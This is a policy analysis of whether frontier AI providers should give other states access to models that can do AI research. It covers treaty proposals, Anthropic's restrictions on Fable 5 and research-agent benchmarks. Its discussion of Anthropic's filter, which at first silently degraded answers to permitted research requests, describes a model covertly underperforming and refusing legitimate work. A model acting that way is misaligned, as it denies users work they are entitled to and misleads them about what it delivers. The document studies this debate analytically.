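# Frontier AI Access and the Recipient's Own AI Research

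## The bargain, and what access to a frontier model gives

Several proposals for the international governance of artificial intelligence would have a state accept limits on the advanced AI it develops at home in exchange for some of the benefits of AI that others develop. One of those benefits is the use of frontier models, the most capable models in existence at a given time. The provider is the state or company that grants access, and the recipient is the state or company that gets it, usually after accepting limits.

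Frontier models can do AI research, including writing training code, launching experiments and reading the results. A recipient that agreed to hold back from its own project in exchange for a model could use that model to work on the project anyway.

### The exchange

The precedent for this bargain is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to seek them and get help with civilian nuclear energy. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, Stafford and Trager (2022) built a formal model of the same trade for AI. In the model, two competitors accumulate knowledge over time. Their discoveries bring benefits, but some turn out to harm both sides, and whoever first reaches a transformative AI gains a large prize at the other's expense. The leader can sometimes keep the laggard out of the race by sharing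 some of its discoveries.

Paying the laggard not to race would fail, so the leader shares knowledge instead. A laggard living on regular payments falls further behind every year, until it could no longer race if it tried. The leader then has no more reason to pay, and a laggard that sees this coming refuses the deal at the start. A lump sum fails too, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader cheats, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing.

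In Stafford and Trager's model, the provider's promise is believable because the recipient can resume racing. This is a problem for anyone who wants access to add nothing to the recipient's own AI capability. If a provider removed the recipient's ability to resume racing, the deal would look safer, but the provider might find nobody willing to sign it.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a fuller package, centred on the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes and share the benefits of safe systems, especially with states that would otherwise gain little. They would also use export controls on chips and cloud computing, among other tools, to stop non-members from undercutting them. The shared benefits would compensate members for the burden of the other commitments. A recipient might choose subsidised access to deployed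 frontier models, help in tailoring them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, training for its own people, or cash. A state that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier hardware and software.

O'Keefe also warned that a badly designed scheme could let a recipient defect and keep shared assets, such as chips or a copy of a model. The same applies to research results, because a state that used a borrowed model to improve its training methods keeps the improvements after the provider closes the account.

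Not everyone who favours sharing has this trade in mind. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), use "benefit sharing" for any effort that helps people in other countries get the economic and social gains from AI, or get them sooner. They find three motives behind the calls for it:

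- inclusive growth and development in poorer countries;
- technological self-determination, so that those countries can shape AI instead of depending on foreign systems;
- geopolitical aims, which include tying access to compliance with safety rules.

The bargain belongs with the geopolitical aims and is hard to reconcile with self-determination. A government that wants benefit sharing so that it can build its own AI is offered AI on condition that it builds less. Dennis and colleagues raise a similar concern in their five challenges, which include the possibility that powerful states would use the benefits to coerce weaker ones into policies against their interests.

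A softer version of the bargain involves no treaty. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, recommended that the US government support access to useful AI applications abroad to reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier computing capacity.

Governments have already begun to negotiate over access, though on other terms. In June 2026 President Trump ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its most advanced models, and the company switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users. *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reported that within days G7 leaders were discussing access for "trusted partners". In July, *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) described Washington as swinging between export controls and wider access for allies. The allies wanted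 the models chiefly for cyber defence, and neither article mentions asking them to limit their own AI development in return.

### Renting a model or holding it

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model, copy it or train it further. The alternative is hosted access, in which the model stays on the provider's computers and the recipient sends requests and gets answers. This usually happens through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another.

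Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, considers two ways to share models from a joint project in which the United States and its allies would pool money and train frontier models together. The project could run a central API for users in all participating nations, or it could send the weights, under tight security, to licensed companies or agencies in each country. Belfield credits the central API with better information security and a lower risk of theft and misuse. But members may want the weights themselves, and a model running nearby answers faster. If the project sends out the weights, inspectors have to watch the licence-holders for copying and for further training that adds dangerous capabilities.

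The project also limits its members' rivals at home through the supply of chips. Manufacturers would sell the most advanced chips to the project first, and perhaps one day only to the project. Private developers could join, build on the project's models, or train smaller models of their own.

With hosted access, the provider can read requests, filter answers, and slow or end the service. It can do none of this once the recipient has its own copy of the model. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay that considers the question from the US government's side, uses this difference to help distinguish benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power between provider and recipient roughly unchanged, from power-sharing, which alters it. Monitored access to advanced models counts as benefit-sharing, while unmonitored access to the top US models counts as power-sharing, as do arrangements such as control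 rights over those models. The essay calls the line fuzzy and suggests that a state asked to give up something as large as its own advanced AI programme may accept only power-sharing in return.

The line between access that shares benefits and access that shifts power looks even less clear once the model can do research. Monitoring can prevent a shift in power only if the monitor can recognise the uses that cause it. If a recipient's engineers can improve their next model through requests that look like ordinary programming, their access can shift power even when the account is monitored.

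### What a coding agent does

Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) describes an agent as a system that uses a language model for reasoning and adds features such as working memory or tool use. A coding agent has a programmer's tools. A person gives it a goal, such as "find out why this training job crashes after six hours". The model replies with a command, and a surrounding program runs it and returns the output. The model reads the output, changes a file, tests again and continues until the job works or the model gives up. This can go on for hours with little supervision.

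With hosted access, the provider supplies the computing power for the model's reasoning in its own data centre. The model's commands can run on the recipient's machines, so the recipient supplies the chips for any experiment the model sets up.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has tried to list all the work that AI research involves. Its *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after a standard catalogue of American jobs and their tasks, divides the work of a frontier company into more than sixty tasks under six headings: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. For a small example of what these tasks involve, suppose a team suspects that its training text contains too many near-copies of the same web pages, and that deleting them would give a better model for the same computing bill.

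Someone must first *decide* that this idea deserves chips more than the other ideas in the queue. The team must then *design* a fair test, which compares pairs of small models that are identical except for the filter. It uses three or four model sizes because a trick that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. To *build* the test, an engineer writes the filter, fits it into the data pipeline and checks that it does not remove all legal contracts just because they share boilerplate.

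In the *run* phase, the models train, possibly for days, while someone watches the error curves and restarts the job when a machine fails. Epoch AI also includes in this phase the upkeep of large clusters and of the systems that serve models to the public. The team then has to *analyse* the results, checking whether the gain is bigger than the difference between two runs that began from different random numbers, and whether it shrinks as the models grow. Finally, they *communicate* the results by writing a memo and trying to persuade the people in charge of the next big training run to adopt the filter. Those people decide whether to adopt it and then what to test next.

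Epoch AI's researchers rate each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. At 3, the AI does large chunks of the task under close direction, and at 4, it completes most of the task from a general request. They admit the ratings are subjective. They also split the tasks that require research taste more finely than the rest, because people disagree about how soon AI will manage them. The list describes how humans do research now, so agents might skip the memo or make progress in a way that doesn't resemble the six phases.

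### What goes into the work, and who receives it

These phases depend on four inputs: skilled labour, compute (the processing capacity to train models, run experiments and serve users), data, and know-how. Know-how covers the training recipe, meaning the settings, data choices and practical tricks that a laboratory does not publish. Belfield lists chips, talent, data and energy; energy counts here as part of compute.

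Dennis and colleagues treat talent, computing power, data and information about training methods as development resources, and access to finished AI systems as a separate thing to share. A rented coding agent fits both categories, because it is a finished system that supplies labour, which is a development resource. It may also provide some know-how, and the text it writes can serve as training data, but it doesn't provide chips for large training runs. The value of access therefore depends on which inputs the recipient already has. Two imagined recipients will illustrate the extremes.

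The near-frontier rival has strong researchers and a few companies whose best models trail the provider's by months, but it cannot get enough advanced chips. China under the US-led export controls is the closest real case. The rival has ideas it lacks the compute to test, and it gives up a great deal by accepting limits.

The state with a small AI sector has some capable engineers and a university cluster, but no company that has trained anything near the frontier. It lacks all four inputs. It would give up little for now by promising not to build frontier models, and it would mostly use the access in hospitals, offices and schools. In Stafford and Trager's model, when the prize for winning is high, a deal is possible only if the gap between the sides is neither too small nor too large. By that logic, the small state has little to bargain with because it cannot credibly threaten to race.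 Its case for access rests more on the development motives that Dennis and colleagues describe, or on a coalition's wish for members.

### Closing the gap, compared with what?

People who say that access would help a recipient "close the gap" may be comparing a recipient that has access with any of three baselines. One is the same recipient working without AI. Another is the same recipient using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The third is the provider, whose own researchers use the same models or better ones.

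The answers can be far apart, as an invented example shows. A recipient makes one unit of research progress a month without AI, 1.2 with open-weight models and 1.5 with a hosted frontier model, while the provider makes 1.8. Each figure is the pace of a whole organisation, with all its bottlenecks included. The ratio between two such paces for the same organisation is its research speed-up. This can be much smaller than researcher uplift, which is the factor by which AI multiplies a researcher's output with compute held fixed. The provider starts with a six-month lead, meaning that the recipient's best models are six months behind the provider's.

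| What the recipient uses | Progress per month | Provider's lead after one year |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.0 | 11.3 months |
| Open-weight models | 1.2 | 10 months |
| Hosted frontier model | 1.5 | 8 months |

Access to a frontier model brings a gain of 50 per cent over having no AI. The gain over using open-weight models is 25 per cent, and this is the marginal uplift, the part that the provider could withhold. The comparison with open-weight models matters because they are already widely available. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in their summary of *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, put downloads of open models in the hundreds of millions, across more than 150 countries. A recipient with access still falls further behind the provider, but by two months over the year instead of four.

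That last result depends on the provider keeping up its pace, but some supporters of the bargain want it to slow down. *Sharing the AI Windfall* gives this as one of its reasons for securing an American lead, since the leading project could then slow down and do more safety work. If the provider stops advancing altogether and the recipient breaks its promise and carries on, the recipient catches up in nine months with open-weight models and in a little over seven with the hosted model. Access to the hosted model therefore shortens the provider's pause by almost two months.

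## The case for withholding research help

Some people would share AI with a recipient and still refuse it any help with building frontier models. A hospital could use the provider's model to read scans, but an engineer could not use it to plan a large training run. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI agents speed up AI research.
2. The recipient is short of what agents supply, which is mainly skilled labour.
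3. If the agreement fails, nobody can take back the knowledge and models that the recipient has gained.
4. The recipient may build dangerous systems with weaker safeguards than the provider's.

If all four hold, every month of access makes it easier for the recipient to break its promise and makes the result worse if it does. Anthropic has acted on a version of this argument in one of its products, and a research institute has written a version into a draft treaty.

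### Anthropic's concern about other developers

Section 6.1 of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists several ways the company's work might speed up its competitors. They could train their own models on answers from Anthropic's Claude models, a practice called distillation that breaks the company's terms of service. They could obtain its trade secrets, or study its models to work out how it had improved them. Its commercial success could also draw more investment and chip production into the industry. So even if Anthropic kept the direct risks of its own models low, it might be helping others build equally risky systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards".

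Anthropic was not sure that faster progress is harmful overall. In a footnote, it observed that faster progress leaves less time to study models that are capable enough to be informative but not yet dangerous, to improve safeguards, and to pass laws. But faster progress might also preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. It might also make advanced AI more likely to come from today's training methods, which Anthropic thinks are less prone to produce dangerous goals, and to arrive before chips are as plentiful as they could be. The report treats acceleration as a caveat to its finding that risks were low.

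The point about democracies depends on whose AI research is speeding up. If the recipient is an authoritarian rival, helping it shrinks the lead that Anthropic hoped to preserve, so one reason for tolerating acceleration becomes a reason against it.

In June, when it released Fable 5, Anthropic extended its concern to customers who simply ask Claude to do AI research, a case not covered by the routes listed in February. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model repeated the passage about safeguards and announced limits on help with frontier development. The limits cover work such as building the systems for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), spreading a training run over many machines, and designing AI chips. Anthropic already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models. It argued that a technical block would avoid speeding up the people most willing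 to ignore that rule.

The card's original wording, which Willison (2026) copied onto his blog, gave another reason for the limits: recent models could accelerate their own development. The restriction at first weakened the model's answers without notice to the user, but Anthropic soon revised it. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* quotes one critic who called the restriction "shockingly hostile".

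### Do-not-assist rules

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop the development of superintelligence everywhere, including in those two countries. Superintelligence means AI much smarter than people at every kind of thinking, and MIRI believes that anyone who builds it with present methods will probably cause a catastrophe.

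The coalition would ban any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. It would also restrict research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, because better methods would let a developer get the same model from fewer chips. A technical body would classify this research as either *controlled*, which members could continue under monitoring, or *prohibited*, which nobody could do.

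The do-not-assist rule bars members from funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing research in the prohibited class, or supplying it with "controlled tools or chips". Similarly, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states with nuclear weapons promise not to help other states acquire them. Scher and colleagues want the list of forbidden acts to be long because a project can span several countries. They give the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Each of the three states would be responsible for its part.

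A post by MIRI's governance team pairs this rule with rewards for membership. Members would get time on the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful applications, and poorer members would also get technical help and pay a smaller share of the costs. States outside the coalition could not buy advanced chips. Scher and colleagues add that the coalition could, if necessary, stop outsiders from renting chips remotely or using models through an API.

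Inside the coalition, the draft leaves a good deal of access open:

- running AI services that already exist, such as current versions of ChatGPT, on chips in monitored facilities;
- research on particular applications, including drug discovery, materials, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks;
- training small models freely, and medium-sized ones with approval and by approved methods.

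A coding agent is hard to place in this scheme because it is an existing AI service, which members may run, but it can also do research that members may not do. Scher and colleagues allowed existing models to keep running because, as of August 2025, those models did not obviously seem able to do much to advance superintelligence. They wrote that a model able to automate much of AI research would change this. The coalition would then have to police how people used models as well as how they trained them, which would require more invasive monitoring and might be impossible.

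Models have improved greatly since then. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic said in August 2026 that it was seeing signs of acceleration in its models' ability to do research and development on their own. A coalition that adopted the draft today would have to decide whether a frontier coding agent is itself a controlled tool. If it is, the do-not-assist rule would forbid providers from supplying one for prohibited research, and providers would need a way to know what each customer was doing with it.

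### Safety, strategy and commercial interest

MIRI's proposal rests purely on safety. If faster progress is dangerous wherever it happens, the provider's own research is as much a problem as the recipient's, and Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would lose its lead under their agreement.

The strategic argument is that the leading country must keep its lead in AI. This gives a provider reason to deny research help to a rival country while continuing the research at home, but little reason to deny it to a small ally. Anthropic used both this argument and a safety argument in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It warned that copied models would probably lack safeguards against uses such as making biological weapons, and that authoritarian governments could use them for cyberattacks, disinformation and mass surveillance. Only the first warning applies to a careless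 developer in a friendly country.

Anthropic's position on its own pace is somewhere between the two. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* quotes the company as saying that effectively slowing AI development would "likely be a good thing". But it would not pause alone. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* explains that Anthropic wants any slowdown to be coordinated worldwide so that the least cautious developers cannot use it to catch up. In August, Anthropic had no plan to release an internal model that appeared stronger than anything it offered, but Axios reported that the company was not slowing its development broadly.

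Either argument can also serve a commercial interest, because a company that cared nothing for safety would still want to stop customers from using its product to build a competitor. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) formally models why such companies go too fast. Each laboratory counts only its own share of a danger that everyone faces, but keeps the full benefit of finishing sooner and the better odds of winning the market. In the model, a common rule on the pace of research reduces the risk much more than restraint by one laboratory.

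A laboratory loses little by refusing to help its rivals, so the refusal is weak evidence that it is worried about safety. Accepting limits on its own research, or refusing a careless customer who was never going to compete with it, would be better evidence. A recipient in treaty talks has good reason to look for such evidence. The premises of the argument for withholding help could still be true even if the laboratory profits from them.

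### Where each premise could fail

The first premise does not require AI to replace researchers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes agents that run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents. Even so, Anthropic found in June that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of its own rate of progress. In August the company still placed itself below that threshold, but with less confidence, SiliconANGLE reported.

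The argument requires much less than a doubling. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report's discussion of automated research and objected that it overlooked substantial acceleration short of full automation. In the earlier invented example, a 25 per cent gain was worth two months a year to the recipient.

The premise depends on how much agents speed up the whole organisation's research, so it fails if they mostly speed up work that was not holding research back. For example, engineers might write the code for an experiment in half the time but wait just as long for chips to run it on.

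The argument for the second premise is that good AI researchers are scarce. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably a few hundred are critical to frontier development. MIRI's team fears that if even a few of them moved to a country outside the agreement, they would give that country's programme a disproportionate boost. A capable AI agent could provide some of the same boost without anyone moving.

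But the near-frontier rival, the recipient that worries providers most, is mainly short of chips. The premise holds for such a rival only if extra labour can make up for missing chips, chiefly by finding training methods that need fewer of them. MIRI's team thinks a country with little compute could in principle cancel out the coalition's advantage this way, but only after many years of research. Agents might shorten that research, or the chip shortage might limit them too, because new methods have to be tested on chips. The premise also fails if open-weight models already supply most of the labour that the recipient lacks. Whether it holds for a given recipient therefore depends on which input is holding that recipient back, and how much of that input a hosted model would add to what the recipient can get elsewhere.

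The third premise is the hardest to dispute. Under the MIRI draft, a state must give twelve months' notice before it leaves, and during that time the coalition can take steps to remove the state's capacity to build superintelligence. The departing state must help disable its chip clusters. Inspectors can count chips, and chips wear out, but a better training method could be harder to remove because it may fit in a short document or in an engineer's memory.

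What the recipient keeps can be roughly estimated from a trend cited by Scher and colleagues, in which the computing needed to train a model of given ability falls to a third each year. If access brought a recipient six months further along that trend than it would otherwise have got, it could train the same model after leaving with about 42 per cent less computing. Two years of progress at that rate would cut the requirement to a ninth, so a model that now needs nine times the treaty's limit would fit just under it. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, the most anyone could keep outside a monitored facility, could complete a run of that size in about two years.

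The advantage disappears if everyone else soon learns the same methods, or if newer ones replace them. Cryptography is a mixed precedent. *Restricting dangerous research* recounts how Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method in 1976 that let anyone encrypt a message to another person without having that person's secret key. The US government could no longer keep the idea secret, but according to Scher and colleagues, it used arms-export rules to hold back private development and use of cryptography until 1996. For AI, the risk depends on how long a privately discovered training method stays ahead of public knowledge. If it stays ahead for only a few months, the provider has little to fear from a breakdown years later.

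The fourth premise compares the recipient with the provider, so it could be wrong about either. The recipient might be just as careful, or might use the agents mainly for safety research. The provider might be less careful than it thinks. Axios reported that in its August assessment, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low" after recent cybersecurity incidents. The pure safety argument doesn't depend on this premise, because in MIRI's view nobody's safeguards are good enough for superintelligence. The strategic argument doesn't depend on it either, since a careful rival can still overtake the provider.

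Anthropic's own argument does depend on the comparison, but it was about customers who break the company's rules. A state that has signed a treaty and let inspectors in has given some evidence that it will keep to the terms. Inspectors could then try to check whether its developers are careful by looking at how they test their models, guard the weights and respond when a test goes badly. If the state refuses those checks, the provider has only the state's promise to go on.

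## The case for sharing access, in full or within limits

Opponents of the do-not-assist rule and Anthropic's limits on Fable 5 fall into two groups. Some want frontier models open to any researcher, including one training a competing model. Others would refuse help with frontier training but share nearly everything else, on terms the recipient could rely on.

### Who gets to use the best model

A provider that refuses to help others with AI research usually keeps using the model for its own. Jeremy Howard, who heads the non-profit research group Fast.ai, objected to this within hours of Fable's release. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes his complaint that the top laboratory was letting itself use its top model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. He wrote that the frontier would keep advancing and the imbalance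 of power would grow. The imbalance does grow under the invented figures used earlier, where a recipient refused the hosted model ends the year two months further behind than one that has it.

*After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also reports that Howard proposed the opposite rule. The laboratory with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else could. The frontier could still advance, because the leader's staff could carry on with older tools, though Howard wrote that it would stand still "by definition". Suppose the rule cut the provider's pace from 1.8 units a month to 1.2, while the recipient kept the hosted model and its pace of 1.5. The frontier would advance a third more slowly, and the recipient, starting six months behind, would catch up after three years. If the recipient then took the lead,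 the rule would apply to it, and it would have to stop using its own top-ranked model for research.

People who withhold help on strategic grounds want the imbalance. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic called for tighter controls on Chinese laboratories' computing power and on their copying of American models, so that democracies could avoid a neck-and-neck race. Howard's rule would create that race. It would also require someone to check how the leading laboratory uses its own model on its own machines.

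MIRI can answer Howard's objection differently, because Scher and colleagues would stop the dangerous research in the provider's country too. The objection applies to one-sided restrictions, and a treaty that also bound the provider would answer much of it. Some of the worry about power would remain. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, which takes the case for restraint seriously, warns that many forms of international restraint tend to concentrate power and centralise AI development.

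### Open science and the suspicion of monopoly

Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and until recently led work at the research institute AI2, wrote that the restriction painted Anthropic as "anti-science, and therefore anti-progress and anti-safety". He argues more fully in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that AI stays safe partly because a few people outside the big laboratories study how models work and help others use them, and they were the ones losing access to the best tool.

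Lambert accepted the cybersecurity and biology filters, which notified users when triggered, and asked why AI research was not treated the same way. Anthropic then made the change. A flagged request now visibly falls back to an older model, Opus 4.8, and programs that use the API get a reason for the refusal. Lambert credited the company for this but said it did not fully repair the broken trust.

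Anthropic defends the restriction as narrow. It expected to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic and said that the vast majority of coding and machine-learning work would go through as before. But share of traffic is a poor measure of the harm to science, because so few people work on frontier training that a filter could block most of their requests and still affect almost none of the total. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, feared that the restriction would also harm cancer and Alzheimer's researchers whose projects have an AI component. Anthropic conceded that its filters might flag a larger number of harmless requests while it was refining the filters.

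Lambert also doubts that one private company can keep control of such a powerful technology. He expects governments to want it either under their own control or open, and considers an open ecosystem much safer. Toh and Jain (2026) make the main counterargument in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, that a developer cannot control a copy somebody else holds. They cite an experiment that undid the safety training of a large open model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, with less than $200 of computing. That is a reason to keep the most capable models hosted, though developers could still let Lambert's colleagues use them for research.

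Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science and technology policy, was concerned that the hidden limits had given much more credibility to the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". A government that believes this will see any safety clause in a treaty as protection for the provider's companies.

Those who would withhold research help can reply that the rule may still be sound, and they could let someone else write it. Toh and Jain would have national AI safety institutes and an international standards body classify models. A recipient might trust the international body more, since a national institute answers to the provider's government.

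### Access that might stop

A state will not give up much for a service that could disappear. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War*, Matthew Ferren, who used to work on cyber strategy at the US Department of Defense, argued that allies will not adopt American models if developers can silently weaken them or if Washington keeps restricting them without warning. Both had just happened within a single week. Ferren cited Canadian prime minister Mark Carney, who had reportedly warned G7 leaders about relying on US models. Gillies and Ma (2026), in *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*, report that he made the point in Ireland on the eve of the summit. Carney said that nobody had done anything wrong so far, but that countries would be doing wrong if they didn't "build out and diversify".

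Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that most countries have to import frontier AI because no country outside the United States and China has enough capital, energy, chips and talent to build it. Relying on weaker models would expose a country's firms to better-equipped competitors and its networks to better-equipped attackers. Importers therefore face three risks, in increasing order of severity: the exporter may raise prices or stop selling the full-powered version, ration supply when computing is short, or cut them off. If exporters don't offer terms that make these risks tolerable, Leicht expects some states to try to build their own models and fail.

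This matters for the bargain because a provider offers access partly to make other countries less eager for a frontier programme of their own, and unreliable access could make them more eager. Signs of this have appeared since June. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, thinks the brief shutdown has made Europe want its own AI more. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a letter in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, describes businesses and states hurrying to secure AI that nobody else can shut off.

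But some of that appetite predates the shutdown. The Next Web's *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis* describes a $2.3 billion Canadian AI strategy that includes a national supercomputer and computing under Canadian control. Carney launched it on 4 June, about a week before the shutdown.

Spending on this scale does not produce a frontier model, which gives those who would withhold access a strong reply. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency preserving choice between the United States and China* expects five American companies to invest more than $700 billion in capital in 2026, and argues that scattered national projects costing a few billion each have little effect on the strategic balance. In *The Moonshot*, published in June, Leicht (2026) estimates that a serious attempt by allied democracies would need roughly $500 billion over four years and about three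 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, but he does not expect governments to pay for it.

His budget also includes $3 billion for foreign coding agents over the first 18 months, because the project would start without good ones of its own. In an interview with Reed (2026), Leicht said that researchers without tools such as Codex or Claude Code would be much slower, and that the gap would widen as American laboratories kept using their best internal versions. Unreliable access thus gives an ally a reason to build its own model but takes away one of the tools for building it. Dependable access to coding agents weakens that reason but makes the model easier to build, and which effect is larger depends on how much the agents speed up research.

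The balance also depends on the recipient. An ally with no frontier programme may never start one if it trusts its supplier. A near-frontier rival already has a programme with staff, chips and political backing, and would give it up only if dependable access were worth more to it.

Leicht, in *Cut Off*, suggests a way to make a provider's promise more believable. Allies would offer American companies cheap or guaranteed energy for data centres on their territory, in exchange for a contract that guarantees frontier access. A company that broke the contract would be left with an expensive data centre and no power. In Stafford and Trager's model, the recipient deters the provider from breaking its promise by staying able to race. Under Leicht's proposal, it could do so by controlling the electricity, without needing an AI programme. But the model's weights might then be stored outside the United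 States, and Leicht admits that badly secured data centres would make theft easier.

The reliability argument supports less than full access. Ferren himself wants steady supply for allies and targeted limits on China's access to advanced cyber capabilities and chips. A provider could announce in advance that it will never help with frontier training and still be dependable for everything else.

### Sharing everything except help with frontier training

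The case for limited access rests on the claim that a country can get most of the economic benefit of AI without any help in building frontier models, since hospitals, tax offices and factories do not pretrain models. To limit access this way, the provider would have to separate the helpful uses from the dangerous one, building frontier models, and supporters disagree about where to draw the line.

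In a January 2026 note for the research group Forethought, William MacAskill draws the line by capability. He considers AI research the most worrying skill a model can have, because fully automating it would probably make progress extremely fast and turn a small lead into a decisive one. He would give an international project a monopoly on training runs that are both very large and aimed at AI that can meaningfully automate machine-learning research or chip design, or produce other potentially catastrophic technologies. Other developers could build anything else, and governments would subsidise especially useful systems, such as those for forecasting or negotiating agreements. Countries outside the project would still get many advanced capabilities, so they would have less reason to race and more to lose by upsetting the arrangement.

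MacAskill's plan requires a computing threshold high enough that the rule applies to only a handful of companies, which would accept close oversight. That might mean capability audits at intervals during training, or project supervisors on the staff. Penalties could include a ban on further training or even prison. He says the plan could fail if the rule missed a dangerous capability, or if somebody trained a permitted model further until it had a prohibited one.

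The audits have a more basic problem. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), testers cannot currently put an upper bound on what a model can do. When a model fails a test, the testers may only have failed to find the right way to ask. The best models on sale today also already write training code, so a provider that adopted MacAskill's line would have to remove that skill from its main product or build a different product.

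Dividing by use avoids this problem, since the provider keeps one model and refuses some requests. Anthropic's revised limits on Fable work this way. The provider has to host the model, because a recipient with the weights could remove the refusals as cheaply as in the Llama experiment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* gives another reason for hosting, which is that under most plausible regimes, a group that wanted to automate forbidden research would need both a capable model's weights and unmonitored chips. Supporters of withholding access can answer that full automation is only the extreme case, and that a recipient would still benefit from research requests that pass for ordinary programming.

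Toh and Jain would base access on both the model's capability and the user's identity. Learners would get deliberately limited models with open weights, researchers and businesses would register for stronger ones, and vetted organisations would use frontier systems through a hosted service that logs every request and can end access. A model goes into the highest tier that any of four criteria indicates, even if its purpose is harmless. One criterion is autonomy, so a coding agent that works for long periods with delegated authority would tend to fall in the top tier even if its other abilities were modest. The dangerous-capability tests they list cover biology, chemistry, cyberattacks, persuasion and self-replication but not AI research, so a treaty would have to add a test for it.

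*Sovereign by necessity* (2026) makes a version of this case for allies. It calls on laboratories to maintain access for national cyber agencies, critical infrastructure operators and incident responders even when they curtail general access. This would protect the customers for whom a sudden cut-off would be most dangerous, and few of them have any reason to train a frontier model.

A provider could also delay access, releasing each model to recipients some months late. Leicht's interview contains arguments for and against this. If a new material takes 24 months to get from discovery to the end of a production line, learning of it a few months late hardly matters. But he expects a small head start to compound as automation shortens those cycles.

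Limited access also has critics who want more sharing. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) warn that "sharing" may amount to dependency. They suggest that India, which was already OpenAI's second-largest market, might use its bargaining power to demand both frontier access and the means to develop such systems locally. The states with the most bargaining power may therefore refuse an offer of access alone.

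### Questions of fact

The camps want different things, but evidence could settle much of what separates them.

1. **What can AI agents do in machine-learning research?** If they can carry a project from idea to result, the line MacAskill wants to draw runs through products already on sale.
2. **How much faster do people work with them?** Howard and Anthropic both assume that the effect is large enough to matter. If it is small, the restriction costs researchers little and protects little.
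3. **Do weaker teams gain more than strong ones?** If they do, sharing a model narrows the lead even when the provider uses the same one.
4. **How far does scarce compute limit the gain?** A rival that already has more ideas than chips to test them on may get little from extra labour.
5. **Can a model pass on secret training methods?** Know-how that leaks this way would stay with the recipient after the provider closed the account.
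6. **What do closed models add to open-weight ones?** Graylin and Rosenwasser, writing in Lawfare, argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. If open models are nearly as good, a refusal costs trust and achieves little.
7. **Can a model help with chip design and hardware?** Anthropic has defended its limits partly as protection for the American and allied edge in chips and the software that runs them. Help here could ease a rival's shortage directly.
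8. **Can a provider tell AI research from ordinary software work?** Any division by use depends on this.
9. **Can delays and access tiers hold back a recipient's AI research without costing it most of the economic benefit?** If they can, a provider would not have to recognise every forbidden request.

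## What AI agents can do in machine-learning research

In some tests of AI agents as machine-learning researchers, a program scores the result, for example by timing a piece of training code. In others, the agent gets a research question and people judge the paper it writes. Agents now outperform skilled people on many of the program-scored tasks. There is much less evidence on open research questions, and it is mostly unfavourable.

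### Tasks with a score

RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024, gave AI agents and human experts the same seven research-engineering problems. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts made better use of the extra time and scored slightly higher than the agents. The same year, OpenAI published MLE-bench, a set of 75 contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. The best agent at launch did well enough for a medal in about 17 per cent of them. OpenAI's PaperBench, released in 2025, asks agents to reproduce 20 published papers without the original code. The best agent at launch earned 21 per cent of the marks, while doctoral students with 48 hours earned 41 per cent on a few of the papers.

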